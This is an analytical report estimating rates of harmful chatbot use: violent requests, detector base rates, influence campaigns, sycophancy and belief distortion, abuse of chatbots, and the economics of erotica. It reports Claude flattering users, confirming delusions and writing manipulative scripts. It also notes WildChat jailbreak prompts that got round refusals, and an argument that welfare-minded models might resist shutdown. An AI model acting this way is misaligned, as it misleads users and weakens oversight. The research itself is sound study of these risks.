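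The pupils typically asked how to do these things legally. Khoo and colleagues infer that the pupils knew the acts were crimes and wanted a way around the law. It seems at least as likely that the pupils were joking or testing what the chatbot would tolerate. One of the two teachers the researchers interviewed said that pupils who play pranks on the chatbot soon get bored. The other had seen far more inappropriate questions when pupils worked alone than in groups.

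Khoo and colleagues looked for themes in the 26,525 prompts and did not publish counts. Their published examples are consistent with ten prompts about weapons or attacks (about 4 per 10,000) or a hundred (about 38 per 10,000). The logs had no student identifiers, so one child could have typed several of the worst prompts.

Children's use of a classroom chatbot is a poor guide to how they use chatbots in private. Kieserman and colleagues cite an estimate that 72 per cent of US teenagers used an AI companion in the spring of 2025, but their data don't separate children from adults, so they can't show how often teenagers sought violent role-play on Character.AI, which announced in October 2025 that it would ban users under 18.

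### How many users mention suicide

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's October 2025 estimates that, in a given week, 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users expressed suicidal intent and 0.07 per cent showed signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to 1.2 million and 560,000 people. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* also reports the first figure.

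The 0.15 per cent figure, or 15 users in 10,000, isn't comparable with the rates in the table because it counts users rather than conversations. If every user had ten conversations a week, and those 15 each mentioned suicide in one of them, the rate would be 1.5 per 10,000 conversations. The figure also isn't a count of harmful requests, since someone who mentions suicide may be looking for comfort.

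According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at one time searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or distress. A low count of conversations about self-harm or distress from that period would not be evidence that they were rare.

### What one request in 10,000 means at scale

ChatGPT received 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so a billion conversations a week is a plausible round number for it. If users asked for help with violence in one of every 10,000 conversations, that would be 100,000 such conversations a week.

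Most of those will come from people with no plan to hurt anyone. If we guess that 1 per cent come from someone who might act, there would be 1,000 serious cases a week. If we guess 0.1 per cent, there would be 100.

Suppose the company runs a detector over every conversation. It catches 90 per cent of requests for help with violence and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of all other conversations.

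| Type of conversation | Per week | Alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for help with violence, serious | 1,000 | 900 |
| Request for help with violence, not serious | 99,000 | 89,100 |
| Everything else | 999,900,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000,000 | 10,089,000 |

Only one alert in 112 is a request for help with violence, and only about one in 11,200 is a serious request. If each reviewer could read 1,000 alerts a week, the company would need about 10,000 reviewers. The detector looks accurate on any single conversation, but there are so many innocent conversations that the 1 per cent it wrongly flags far outnumber the real requests. For half of the alerts to be real requests, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

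A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Running another detector with the same error rates on the 10 million alerts would leave about 100,000 false alarms and 81,000 real requests, but it would also miss another 90 of the serious cases. In practice the mistakes won't be independent, because if one detector wrongly flags a realistic thriller, the next often will too.

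According to OpenAI's April 2026 account, automated systems flag conversations, trained staff read the flagged ones in context, and a limited number are investigated further. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Staff also look at behaviour over time, because a message that seems harmless alone can be part of a worrying pattern, which the share of conversations flagged can't measure.

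Very few cases reach the police. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 15 a week, or roughly one for every 6,500 requests in the example of 100,000 a week. The number of referrals can't be used to estimate the number of serious cases, because OpenAI will have missed some and judged others not to be imminent. Rijo points out that the company gave no number of users or conversations for comparison, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, covering the second half of 2026, in early 2027, but has not committed to including any of those figures.

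Even a referral to law enforcement doesn't establish what a user intended. Rijo describes a case that OpenAI linked to as evidence that referrals work. A Brazilian farmer allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil, and the authorities there held the farmer for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

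Missing a case can lead to enormous harm, even though one attacker's conversations would not visibly change any of the rates in this section. Families of victims of a school shooting in British Columbia sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

### Organised users

Organised groups can do harm with requests that look ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned that August. The operators promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Its website carried copied and misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI began by investigating AI-generated social media posts and uncovered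 the rest of the campaign from there.

A request for a post praising a think tank contains nothing violent, hateful or obviously criminal. The deception lay in the hidden Russian origin and the borrowed scholarship, which investigators could establish only by connecting accounts and looking outside the chats. Counting requests would not help either, because a group making 2,000 a week on the service in the example would account for only 0.02 conversations in 10,000.

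OpenAI thinks this campaign reached fairly small audiences despite its elaborate planning. Investigators have to judge an operation by its results, its reach and what it might do next. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists another report, from October 2026, on AI-enabled "false front" operations. Such reports cover only operations that a company found and chose to publish, so they can't be used to estimate how many others are active.

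## How often do people seek manipulation, or ask to be told what they want to hear?

Moderation classifiers often miss two kinds of request because their wording is ordinary. In the first, people want help manipulating someone else. In the second, they want reassurance, a verdict or instructions, and may come away with false beliefs or do things they later regret. The available labels can't show how common the first kind is. For the second, a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations found a severe risk of each of three kinds of distortion in fewer than 1 in 1,000.

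### Help with manipulating someone else

*sharetrawl* labels 6,807 conversations as deception (2.8 per cent of those scored) and 12,564 as misinformation (5.1 per cent). At least 4,373 have both labels, because only 14,998 conversations were flagged in total.

Both figures count conversations rather than requests. The labelling models read the whole conversation, and the documentation doesn't specify whether a label describes what the user asked for or what the chatbot answered. For example, one user might ask for an email that tricks a colleague into paying a fake invoice, while another might ask an honest question about vaccines and get an invented study in reply. Both conversations could be flagged, but only the first user wanted to deceive anyone.

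This matters most for Grok, which accounts for more than half of the flagged conversations. *@grokSet* (2026), a collection of over a million posts from X, shows that users often call on Grok as an authority to settle arguments about elections and wars. If people bring the same arguments to Grok's own app and it gets the facts wrong, its answers could count as misinformation even though the users wanted the truth. Researchers could roughly estimate the demand by hand-labelling the user's side of a few hundred flagged conversations.

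Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how Claude may distort its own users' beliefs and choices, and also found some cases of Claude helping users manipulate other people. They can't estimate how common these cases are, because their first filter removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. The filter missed some. Claude wrote romantic messages that used psychological manipulation, and one group of conversations included scripts for fraud. In about 50 other conversations, users asked for complete news articles, mostly on military and political subjects, that would escape AI detection.

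### Three ways a conversation can mislead its user

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is scrubland, which distorts her beliefs. It could pressure her into ranking economic growth above the wildlife she cares about, which distorts her value judgement. Or it could write her a public comment that misstates her position, which distorts her action.

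A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. They compare this to seeing a doctor, which carries a risk even if the doctor behaves well, because the doctor controls both the patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it.

They took 1,499,397 random conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded those that seemed irrelevant, such as coding help, and kept 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from none to severe on every kind of distortion:

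| Distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | Chatbot leaves a minor error uncorrected | Chatbot supports a questionable belief | Chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgements | User occasionally asks its opinion | User regularly asks it to judge right and wrong | User systematically hands over moral judgement |
| Actions | User asks about minor decisions | User regularly delegates significant decisions | User delegates decisions across many areas of life |

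### How common it is

Anthropic published approximate rates for each level, given here per 10,000 conversations. The last row counts users who seemed vulnerable, for example because of bereavement or a mental health crisis. Distortion was more common where users were more vulnerable, though vulnerability isn't itself a distortion.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | 170 | 41 | 7.6 |
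| Value judgements | 140 | 48 | 4.8 |
| Actions | 210 | 88 | 1.7 |
| Vulnerable user | 250 | 180 | 30 |

One conversation can involve several distortions, so the totals depend on how often they overlap. Between 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 700 conversations had at least one severe rating for distortion, and between 0.9 and 1.9 per cent had at least one moderate or severe rating. Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations.

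The combined figure for moderate and severe cases is more reliable than either figure alone. One person labelled 50 conversations in seven categories, and Opus gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. But an error of one level can greatly change the count of severe cases, because they are rare. About 49 conversations in 10,000 were rated moderate or severe for distorted beliefs. If all of them were really moderate and Opus rated one in six too high, it would report eight severe cases, which is roughly the published figure. If Opus instead rated severe cases too low, the count would miss them. The first filter also discarded some relevant conversations. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it removed 12 per cent of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for distortion or a related risk such as vulnerability.

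The averages depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for distortion, as were about 5 per cent of those about health. The rate for software development was below 1 per cent, and about 40 per cent of all conversations involved software. A service used less for coding could have a much higher average.

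### Verdicts, confirmations and scripts

These patterns come from group summaries made with Anthropic's Clio method, so the quoted phrases are illustrative and not users' exact words.

In conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, Claude mostly agreed with something the user already suspected and rarely made something up. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. Users described glances, emoji and the timing of text messages, and Claude treated them as proof of love. In the severe cases, it agreed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user, or that the user was a prophet. Most of these conversations escalated, with each confirmation supporting a larger claim.

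Users also wanted moral verdicts, especially on their partners. They asked "am I wrong?" or whether something was manipulative, and Claude called the partner toxic or narcissistic after hearing only one side. Some users decided to end relationships on that basis.

Others asked Claude what to write in nearly every message to someone they were dating. Claude supplied the wording, the emoji and the number of hours to wait before replying. Users often sent the text unchanged.

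Sharma and colleagues found that users rarely pushed back, but this partly follows from their definitions. They instructed Opus to treat repeated disagreement as a sign of a healthy conversation, and described users in severe cases of distorted belief as rarely objecting. Conversations in which users argued were therefore less likely to count as distorted.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined 639,000 conversations, each with a different user, and identified about 38,000 (6 per cent) in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Users pushed back in 21 per cent of the conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15 per cent in other areas.

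Claude was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, in 18 per cent of conversations where users pushed back and 9 per cent of those where they didn't. Some users criticised Claude's first assessment or added a lot of one-sided detail until it gave way, so arguing with a chatbot can be a way of asking to be told what you want to hear.

### Did it become more common?

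Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe distortion rose, most sharply from about June 2025.

The cause of the rise is unclear. More vulnerable people may have started giving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Personal topics also became more common, but this doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rates increased within those topics too. The rise began around the release of two new Claude models but continued gradually over several months.

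Another possibility is that better models made fewer basic mistakes. If fewer people complained about broken code, conversations about relationships would make up more of the sample even if their number stayed the same. This effect was probably small. In the monthly ratings, the share of thumbs down fell from 18.5 per cent in May 2025 to 16.3 per cent in October. Even if that drop came entirely from fewer complaints about basic mistakes, it would have raised the share of every other kind of conversation by only about 3 per cent (from 5 per cent to 5.15 per cent, for example).

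### Do users really want this?

Anthropic argues that these users "are not being passively manipulated" because they actively ask for verdicts and scripts. They also tend to rate such conversations highly at the time. For value judgements and actions, though, users' active role is again partly a result of the definitions, since a conversation reaches the higher levels mainly when a user keeps asking. The evidence is more informative for beliefs, where the level depends mostly on what the chatbot does. Even there, most users sought confirmation and built on it.

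People who hope for a particular answer may still want the truth, as when someone asks "am I crazy?" and hopes to hear no. Chatbots also flatter users who haven't asked for it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5 per cent of their messages, though the study looked at delusional spirals, so this rate doesn't describe ordinary use. When one participant suggested that an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle" for research and philosophy.

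In some conversations about marriages, users who had described a spouse as abusive then added context or expressed mixed feelings. Claude typically treated this as a sign that they were minimising the abuse, and gave a more extreme verdict than they were asking for.

The rate of distorted conversations depends on the model's behaviour as well as on what users want. When Anthropic had newer models continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. The logs support the claim that users want verdicts, reassurance and ready-made messages, but they are much weaker evidence that users want to be misled.

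### When people later wish they hadn't asked

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write an angry message to his sister, likes the draft and sends it, but regrets it a week later. The draft matched his momentary preference, but his considered preference is what he would choose with time to think, accurate information and his lasting values in mind. Sharma and colleagues similarly treat values as principles that guide someone across many situations.

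Some Claude users reported regret after sending partners and relatives messages that Claude had written or coached them on. They returned to write "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

Signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270. That is roughly 2 per cent of the 13,172 conversations rated moderate or severe for distorted actions. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, and many people who regret a message would never go back to say so.

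Regret doesn't prove that a decision was bad either. If the man's sister had apologised, he might have been glad he sent the same chatbot draft. A complaint that the message didn't sound like him is better evidence, because it is about the message rather than his sister's reaction.

A lack of regret can be even more misleading. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and most of those users kept believing them. Some had ended relationships or lost money. If a chatbot convinces a woman that her neighbours are spying on her, she may feel grateful for years. To learn her considered preference, we would have to ask whether she would still want that answer if she knew it was false.

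People sometimes want the same response in the moment and in hindsight. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT. About 9.5 per cent expressed serious concern about sycophancy, including that it could validate harmful thoughts. Other users valued the validation, and one credited it with improving a woman's mental health and life. For someone used to harsh criticism, reassurance may be welcome both at the time and years later.

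### When following advice is reasonable

Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as a problem in itself. They accept that people regularly follow advice from doctors, lawyers and friends, often without checking it, and that someone who knows she makes poor decisions when upset may sensibly let another person decide.

Sensible deference can still count as a risk on the rating scale. One example of moderate distortion is a user who asks whether to apply for a job, what to put in the cover letter, what to wear to the interview and whether to follow up. A client might ask a careers adviser the same questions. Many of the moderate cases could be like this, particularly for actions, which have the highest rate of moderate cases and the lowest rate of severe ones.

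Whether it makes sense to defer to a chatbot depends largely on the information available to it. A chatbot may have plenty of information about interviews, and the user can easily check its advice with someone else. But a wife's account of one argument isn't enough to establish whether her husband is a narcissist, so deferring to a chatbot about his character is riskier, even if she asks only once.

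Whether a chatbot should give people advice also depends on what other help they have. Anthropic found that 22 per cent of people who sought guidance mentioned another source of support, such as family, a professional or a website. Others told Claude they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. If a chatbot only told them to decide for themselves, they might have no advice at all.

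## How often do users abuse the chatbot itself?

One in three US chatbot users swore at or insulted ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the past year, according to a study by the company Searchable described in NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026). Derogatory words were rare, at 19.1 of every 10,000 words that people typed or spoke. The share of conversations that include abuse of the chatbot is harder to establish because the labels for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M record insults and harassment but not their target.

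### What the older figures counted

Users were abusing chatbots long before ChatGPT. *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2019) searched 600,000 conversations with US customers for keywords and found abuse in about 5 per cent of the collection, most of it sexually explicit. The paper then sorted the messages using a definition of sexual harassment. It counted crude insults and demands for sex as abuse, but also "Are you gay?", which someone might ask a chatbot out of curiosity. A keyword search can also wrongly flag a question about breast cancer and miss a cruel message written in ordinary words.

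The same paper cites two higher figures: 11 per cent from a 2008 study by De Angeli and Brahnam, and 30 per cent from Worswick, a chatbot developer. It doesn't define either figure. The three figures may be based on different units, so comparing them can't show whether people became more or less polite.

### Counts for present-day chatbots

The closest figures for language models come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where 2.1 per cent of conversations were labelled as harassment, and the first WildChat release, where 2.8 per cent of user turns were labelled as insults. Both labels can apply to a story in which a villain threatens or insults the hero, as well as to a user calling the chatbot stupid.

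Zeng and colleagues used a hostility word list alongside OpenAI's classifier. The list flags some turns that the classifier misses, but neither can identify the target. Researchers could get a usable estimate by labelling the target of each insult by hand in a few thousand flagged turns.

| Source | Unit | What it counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cercas Curry and Rieser | Probably conversations | Keyword matches, mostly sexual | About 5% |
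| LMSYS-Chat-1M, 2023 | Conversations | Harassment of any target, by either side | 2.1% |
| WildChat, first release | User turns | Insults to any target | 2.8% |
| Searchable, 2025 to 2026 | Words | Swear words and slurs | 0.19% |
| Searchable, 2025 to 2026 | Users | Swore at or insulted a chatbot within a year | 33% |

### What Searchable measured

The Searchable study is mainly an analysis of logs, although some news reports call it a survey. It covered 8 million messages sent to the three chatbots between September 2025 and September 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026). The messages were anonymous, according to 葉's *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (2026). The one-in-three figure therefore probably reflects what people typed rather than what they admitted to, but none of these reports explains how Searchable linked messages to individual users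 or determined their sex and age.

A third of users can produce very few abusive conversations. Suppose everyone has 100 conversations a year, and each conversation has the same independent chance q of containing an insult. Then:

1 − (1 − q)^100 = 0.33, so q ≈ 0.4 per cent

That is one conversation in 250, or 0.4 per cent. If a third of users instead insulted the chatbot in one of every ten conversations and the rest never did, the share would be 3.3 per cent, which would also fit the headline.

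Men used 33 per cent more derogatory language than women. If both typed the same number of words, the overall rate of 19.1 per 10,000 words works out at about 21.8 for men and 16.4 for women. Users aged 35 to 44 swore more than those aged 18 to 24. Nevada had the highest rate of any state, at 22.7, and New Jersey's was about half that. If the count covers every swear word and slur, as NEWStalk 870's description suggests, it also includes language that isn't aimed at the chatbot, such as dialogue in a thriller or complaints about a landlord.

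In a survey by Tidio, most respondents reported having sworn at a chatbot at least once, according to TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*. That is more than Searchable's one in three, but Searchable's figure covers only a year. Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI* asked 2,000 people about their attitudes, and 27 per cent agreed that it is fine to be rude to AI because it has no feelings (34 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women). The logs show a difference between the sexes in the same direction, though many people who approve of rudeness to AI may never be rude to it themselves.

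### Does swearing make the answers worse?

Searchable also compared what happened after users complained. By the end of the conversation, the chatbot had fixed 31 per cent of the problems when the complaint contained swearing and 41 per cent when the user made a calm, clear correction. It had left 35 and 24 per cent unfixed. (葉 gives resolution rates of 24 per cent for rude users and 35 per cent for others. Those look like the unfixed rates with the two groups swapped, because 24 Канал quotes Searchable's staff giving both pairs.)

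This doesn't establish that swearing caused the failures. People are more likely to swear when a problem is difficult, and difficult problems are less likely to be solved. Suppose a chatbot fixes 60 per cent of easy problems and 20 per cent of hard ones, whatever the user's tone. If half of the calm complaints and three quarters of the profane ones concern hard problems, it will resolve 40 per cent of the calm complaints and 30 per cent of the profane ones. That difference is almost as large as the observed gap, even though tone has no effect in this example.

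The gap could also exist because a calm correction usually includes information about what went wrong, while a message that is only an insult does not.

An experiment avoids the first problem, because the researcher chooses the tone. Fortune's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* describes one with about 250 prompts, ranging from very polite to very rude. Very rude prompts produced 84.8 per cent accuracy, four percentage points more than very polite ones. That is a difference of at most about five questions, which is weak evidence that rudeness helps. The result does count against the claim that rudeness reliably lowers accuracy, at least in an opening question. A complaint halfway through a failing task could have a different effect.

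### Why people do it

Most of the abuse in Searchable's data looks like frustration. According to 葉, 52 per cent of abusive messages came after the chatbot ignored instructions, gave a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8 per cent came after a refusal or a lecture. Tidio's respondents often swore and said thank you in the same conversation, which also fits a brief loss of temper better than a lasting wish to be cruel.

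Копылова, in *Почему мы унижаем чат-ботов и чем это опасно для нас самих*, describes users who insult a chatbot to see how it will respond and where its limits are. Such testing could account for part of the remaining 40 per cent of abusive messages, but researchers can rarely identify curiosity from a log unless the user mentions it.

Sexual harassment was the main form of abuse in the older data, collected when the best-known assistants often had female voices and names. In 2018, Cercas Curry and Rieser sent typical harassing messages to Alexa, Siri, Google Home, Cortana and other chatbots. Alexa politely refused only 2 per cent of the time and Cortana 17 per cent. The commercial assistants mostly played along, joked or replied that they didn't know. Paid volunteers who rated how acceptable the replies would be at work scored polite refusal highest, at 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scored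 flirting and insulting the user back at 0.34 each. These raters weren't the people doing the harassing, so their scores don't show which reply would make a harasser stop.

Sustained cruelty is the hardest kind of abuse to identify. A user who torments a character played by the chatbot for fifty turns may be writing a horror story or may enjoy being cruel to the chatbot, and the text may be identical in both cases.

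Exchanges about masters and servants are also easy to misread. In Anthropic's 2026 study of 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues describe users who took the servant's role and called Claude "Master", "mistress" or "owner". These users asked permission for basic decisions and wanted Claude to "discipline" or "punish" them, in some cases for more than 100 exchanges. A keyword search might count this as abuse of the chatbot, although the risk is to the user, who is handing over decisions about money and physical safety.

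### Does it spoil people's manners?

Chris Donnelly, Searchable's chief executive, argues that demeaning a chatbot can lead people to treat each other worse. The researchers who ran the rudeness experiment also warn that insulting prompts may contribute to harmful norms of communication. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite a UNESCO report in support of the view that female-voiced assistants reinforce the idea that women are subservient when they respond to harassment submissively or flirtatiously.

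A chatbot answers in sentences, so shouting at one is better practice for shouting at a person than shouting at a washing machine is. This weakens Копылова's comparison of the chatbot to a washing machine, which nobody greets or thanks and some people shout at.

Desmarais (2026) reports in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds* that ChatGPT produced insults, sarcasm and swearing when researchers asked it to respond in heated human arguments. It might therefore respond the same way to users who insult it, although the study did not test this.

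None of this evidence measures how people behave afterwards. A better test would randomly assign users to a chatbot that tolerates insults or one that objects to them, then compare how the two groups treat a human support worker a month later.

### Does it spoil the training data?

If a company trains a model on conversations full of insults, the model could learn to insult users back. One of the systems Cercas Curry and Rieser tested picked its replies from existing text and returned the user's insults 38 per cent of the time.

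Removing abusive words from a chatbot's training data may not stop it from seeming to encourage harassment. The same researchers trained a small model on Reddit conversations after deleting every message that contained abusive words, and 44 per cent of its replies to harassment could still be read as flirting. A reply such as "Please tell me more about that!" contains nothing a word filter would catch, but it sounds like encouragement after a sexual remark.

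A company that deleted every abusive conversation would also lose many examples of its model's failures, since about half of the abuse follows a mistake by the model.

### Anthropic's ban and the objection to it

The remaining reason for concern is that cruelty could harm the chatbot itself, if AI systems can suffer. Anthropic has acted on this possibility more than most companies, though it says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status.

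In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end persistently harmful or abusive conversations. Roth's *Claude AI will end 'persistently harmful or abusive user interactions'* reports Anthropic's explanation that such conversations made Claude show "apparent distress". That phrase describes Claude's behaviour, and a model that has learned from human writing would probably produce distressed-sounding text in response to cruelty whether or not it felt anything, so the logs can't show whether Claude felt distress.

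On 8 October 2026 Anthropic also announced a rule for users, banning "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. The rule is part of a wider revision, described in Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), that took effect on 12 November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the rule applies only to extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes and model testing remain allowed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) adds that Claude may end extreme conversations in Anthropic's chat product and in Claude Code, its programming tool.

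NEWStalk 870 overstated Anthropic's rule when it told its audience that the company was warning users not to swear. At least 60 per cent of the abusive messages in Searchable's data followed a failure, a refusal or a lecture, and most of those would presumably count as frustration. The exemptions for fiction and testing cover much of the rest. Enforcing the rule will depend on judging users' purposes from transcripts, which are poor evidence of purpose.

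Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects the reasoning behind such measures. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that he argues AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. If he is right, the ban protects no victim, and the case for it has to rest on users' habits or on training data. A supporter could answer that even a small chance of suffering might justify a rule that restricts users so little, since hardly anyone needs to be pointlessly cruel to a chatbot.

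Suleyman also objects that models will be very hard to control if they learn in training that their welfare matters. In December, TechSpot reported that he called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" for this reason. A model that valued its own welfare might, for example, resist being retrained or switched off. This argument is weaker against the ban than against the conversation-ending feature, because a company can suspend a cruel user's account without teaching the model anything about its own interests. But a model that decides when to leave a conversation has to count some ways of being treated as reasons to stop working, unless the company gives that decision to a separate program.

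## How does this demand press on product design?

A small group of heavy users can supply a large part of a chatbot's traffic and subscriptions, so a company that refuses what they want can lose a disproportionate share of its income. If it permits the content, it takes on legal, payment and reputational problems that can cost more than that income. Since 2021, companies have variously refused sexual content, withdrawn it, planned to offer it behind an age check, promoted it, and excluded minors. Several have changed course within months.

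### What refusal and permission cost

Power users have the most reason to leave after a refusal, because they use the product most and can easily find a more permissive service. When one leaves, the company loses many sessions and often a subscription.

A hypothetical app has a million users, of whom 30,000 (3 per cent) want erotica. The other 970,000 have 10 sessions a month each, and 4 per cent of them pay $10 a month for a subscription. If the app permits erotica, the 30,000 have 60 sessions each and 30 per cent of them subscribe. The app then spends $30,000 a month on age checks and moderation, and 1 per cent of the other subscribers cancel in protest but keep using the free version. If the app refuses erotica, half of the 30,000 leave. Those who stay have 20 sessions each, and 10 per cent of them subscribe.

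| Per month | Refuse | Permit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users who want erotica | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Their sessions | 300,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Other users' sessions | 9,700,000 | 9,700,000 |
| Subscriptions from users who want erotica | $15,000 | $90,000 |
| Subscriptions from other users | $388,000 | $384,120 |
| Age checks and moderation | $0 | $30,000 |
| Income after these costs | $403,000 | $444,120 |

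Allowing this content brings 15 per cent more sessions and about $493,000 more a year. But one legal claim costing $5 million would wipe out ten years of that gain, so allowing it pays only if the yearly chance of such a claim is below about one in ten. Apple's rules also ban overtly sexual or pornographic apps, and an app removed from its store could lose most of its customers.

A large company could lose money by allowing erotica. If the same app also earned $10 million a month from businesses and lost 1 per cent of that revenue because of the erotica, the loss would be $100,000 a month, which is more than the users who want erotica pay in total. A small companion app with no corporate customers has much less to lose.

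Tong (2023) reported in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* that the companion app Replika had 2 million users and 250,000 paying subscribers. For $69.99 a year, users could make their chatbot a romantic partner. If every subscriber paid that fee, subscriptions would bring in about $17.5 million a year. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, said the company embraced sexual role-play once it realised this could increase subscriptions. Eugenia Kuyda, the chief executive, disputed that Replika had lured users with promises of sex.

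Investors, however, can discourage companies from offering pornographic content. Many large venture-capital firms avoid pornography for fear of damage to their reputations. According to Tong, Character.AI removed pornographic content from its app and soon afterwards raised more than $200 million, over eleven times the Replika estimate. Character.AI said it had never supported such content. This doesn't prove that removing the content secured the money, since the site's traffic had also grown from under 10,000 visits to 65 million in a few months.

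### Refusing

WildChat's logs cover a period when the chatbot's underlying models became stricter. In April and May 2023, moderation classifiers flagged a larger share of the chatbot's replies than of users' turns. After June, they flagged a larger share of users' turns, and the flagged share of replies fell sharply and kept falling. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to OpenAI's model update on 27 June 2023.

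Flagged requests may have fallen too, but by less than flagged replies, which were more common than flagged requests at the start and less common by the end. The update therefore seems to have changed replies more than requests. Over the whole period, at least one of two classifiers flagged 10.46 per cent of user turns and 6.58 per cent of replies.

In the same weeks, WildChat's team also suspended its GPT-4 chat page to save money, so only its GPT-3.5 page had traffic from July to October 2023. If GPT-4 users received more erotica than GPT-3.5 users, the suspension would have lowered the flagged share of replies. But the decline continued after the page returned, which suggests that the suspension was not the main cause.

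Some users tried to get round the refusals. The seven most common prompts for doing so, many of them copied from social media, appear 9,845 times in the first WildChat release. About half of these attempts produced a flagged reply. At most 1,297 of roughly 205,000 users made them, so a refusal policy has to withstand repeated attempts by well under 1 per cent of users. The log doesn't record how many others gave up or went to another service.

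The demand also appears in the logs of products that refuse to meet it. Iconiq, the company behind the chatbot Kuki, told Tong that a quarter of the more than one billion messages Kuki had received were sexual or romantic, even though the company had designed Kuki to deflect them.

### Withdrawing what users already had

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model continues whatever story the player types. In 2021 the game relied on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI demanded that the game's developer, Latitude, stop sexual content involving children. Latitude agreed with the ban but not with the timetable. According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude had to build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked fantasy violence and sexual content involving adults. Latitude feared that OpenAI would otherwise shut the game down.

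The rushed filter angered players. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, they complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" could trigger a warning. Players also objected to Latitude's plan to have staff read flagged stories, because many had written private erotica about adults. Some claimed to have cancelled their subscriptions, though angry posts are poor evidence of how many did. In an August 2021 update quoted by Techdirt, Latitude said it had agreed with OpenAI on a looser approach that would no longer block players when an input was flagged.

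Latitude had little freedom to set its own policy because it had only one supplier. A company that builds on someone else's model can lose its whole product over content that a minority of its users want.

Replika's withdrawal in February 2023 affected people who regarded their chatbot as a partner. Travis Butterworth, who had "married" his Replika in the app, told Tong that she had become "a shell of her former self". Another user compared the change to a lobotomy. Both chose to speak to a reporter, so their accounts don't show how many of the 2 million users felt the same way.

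Kuyda said that she acted to set safety and ethical standards, and that neither investors nor regulators had influenced her. Italy's data protection authority had moved against the app that same month, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, describe the restriction as a response to the Italian action. The timing is consistent with their account but doesn't prove why Kuyda made the decision. In late March she let users return to the old version, but only if they had joined before February.

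Removing erotic role-play from a chatbot can hurt the dependent users whom a safety policy is supposed to protect. A company that never offers the feature avoids that harm, which is a reason to study its effects before launching it.

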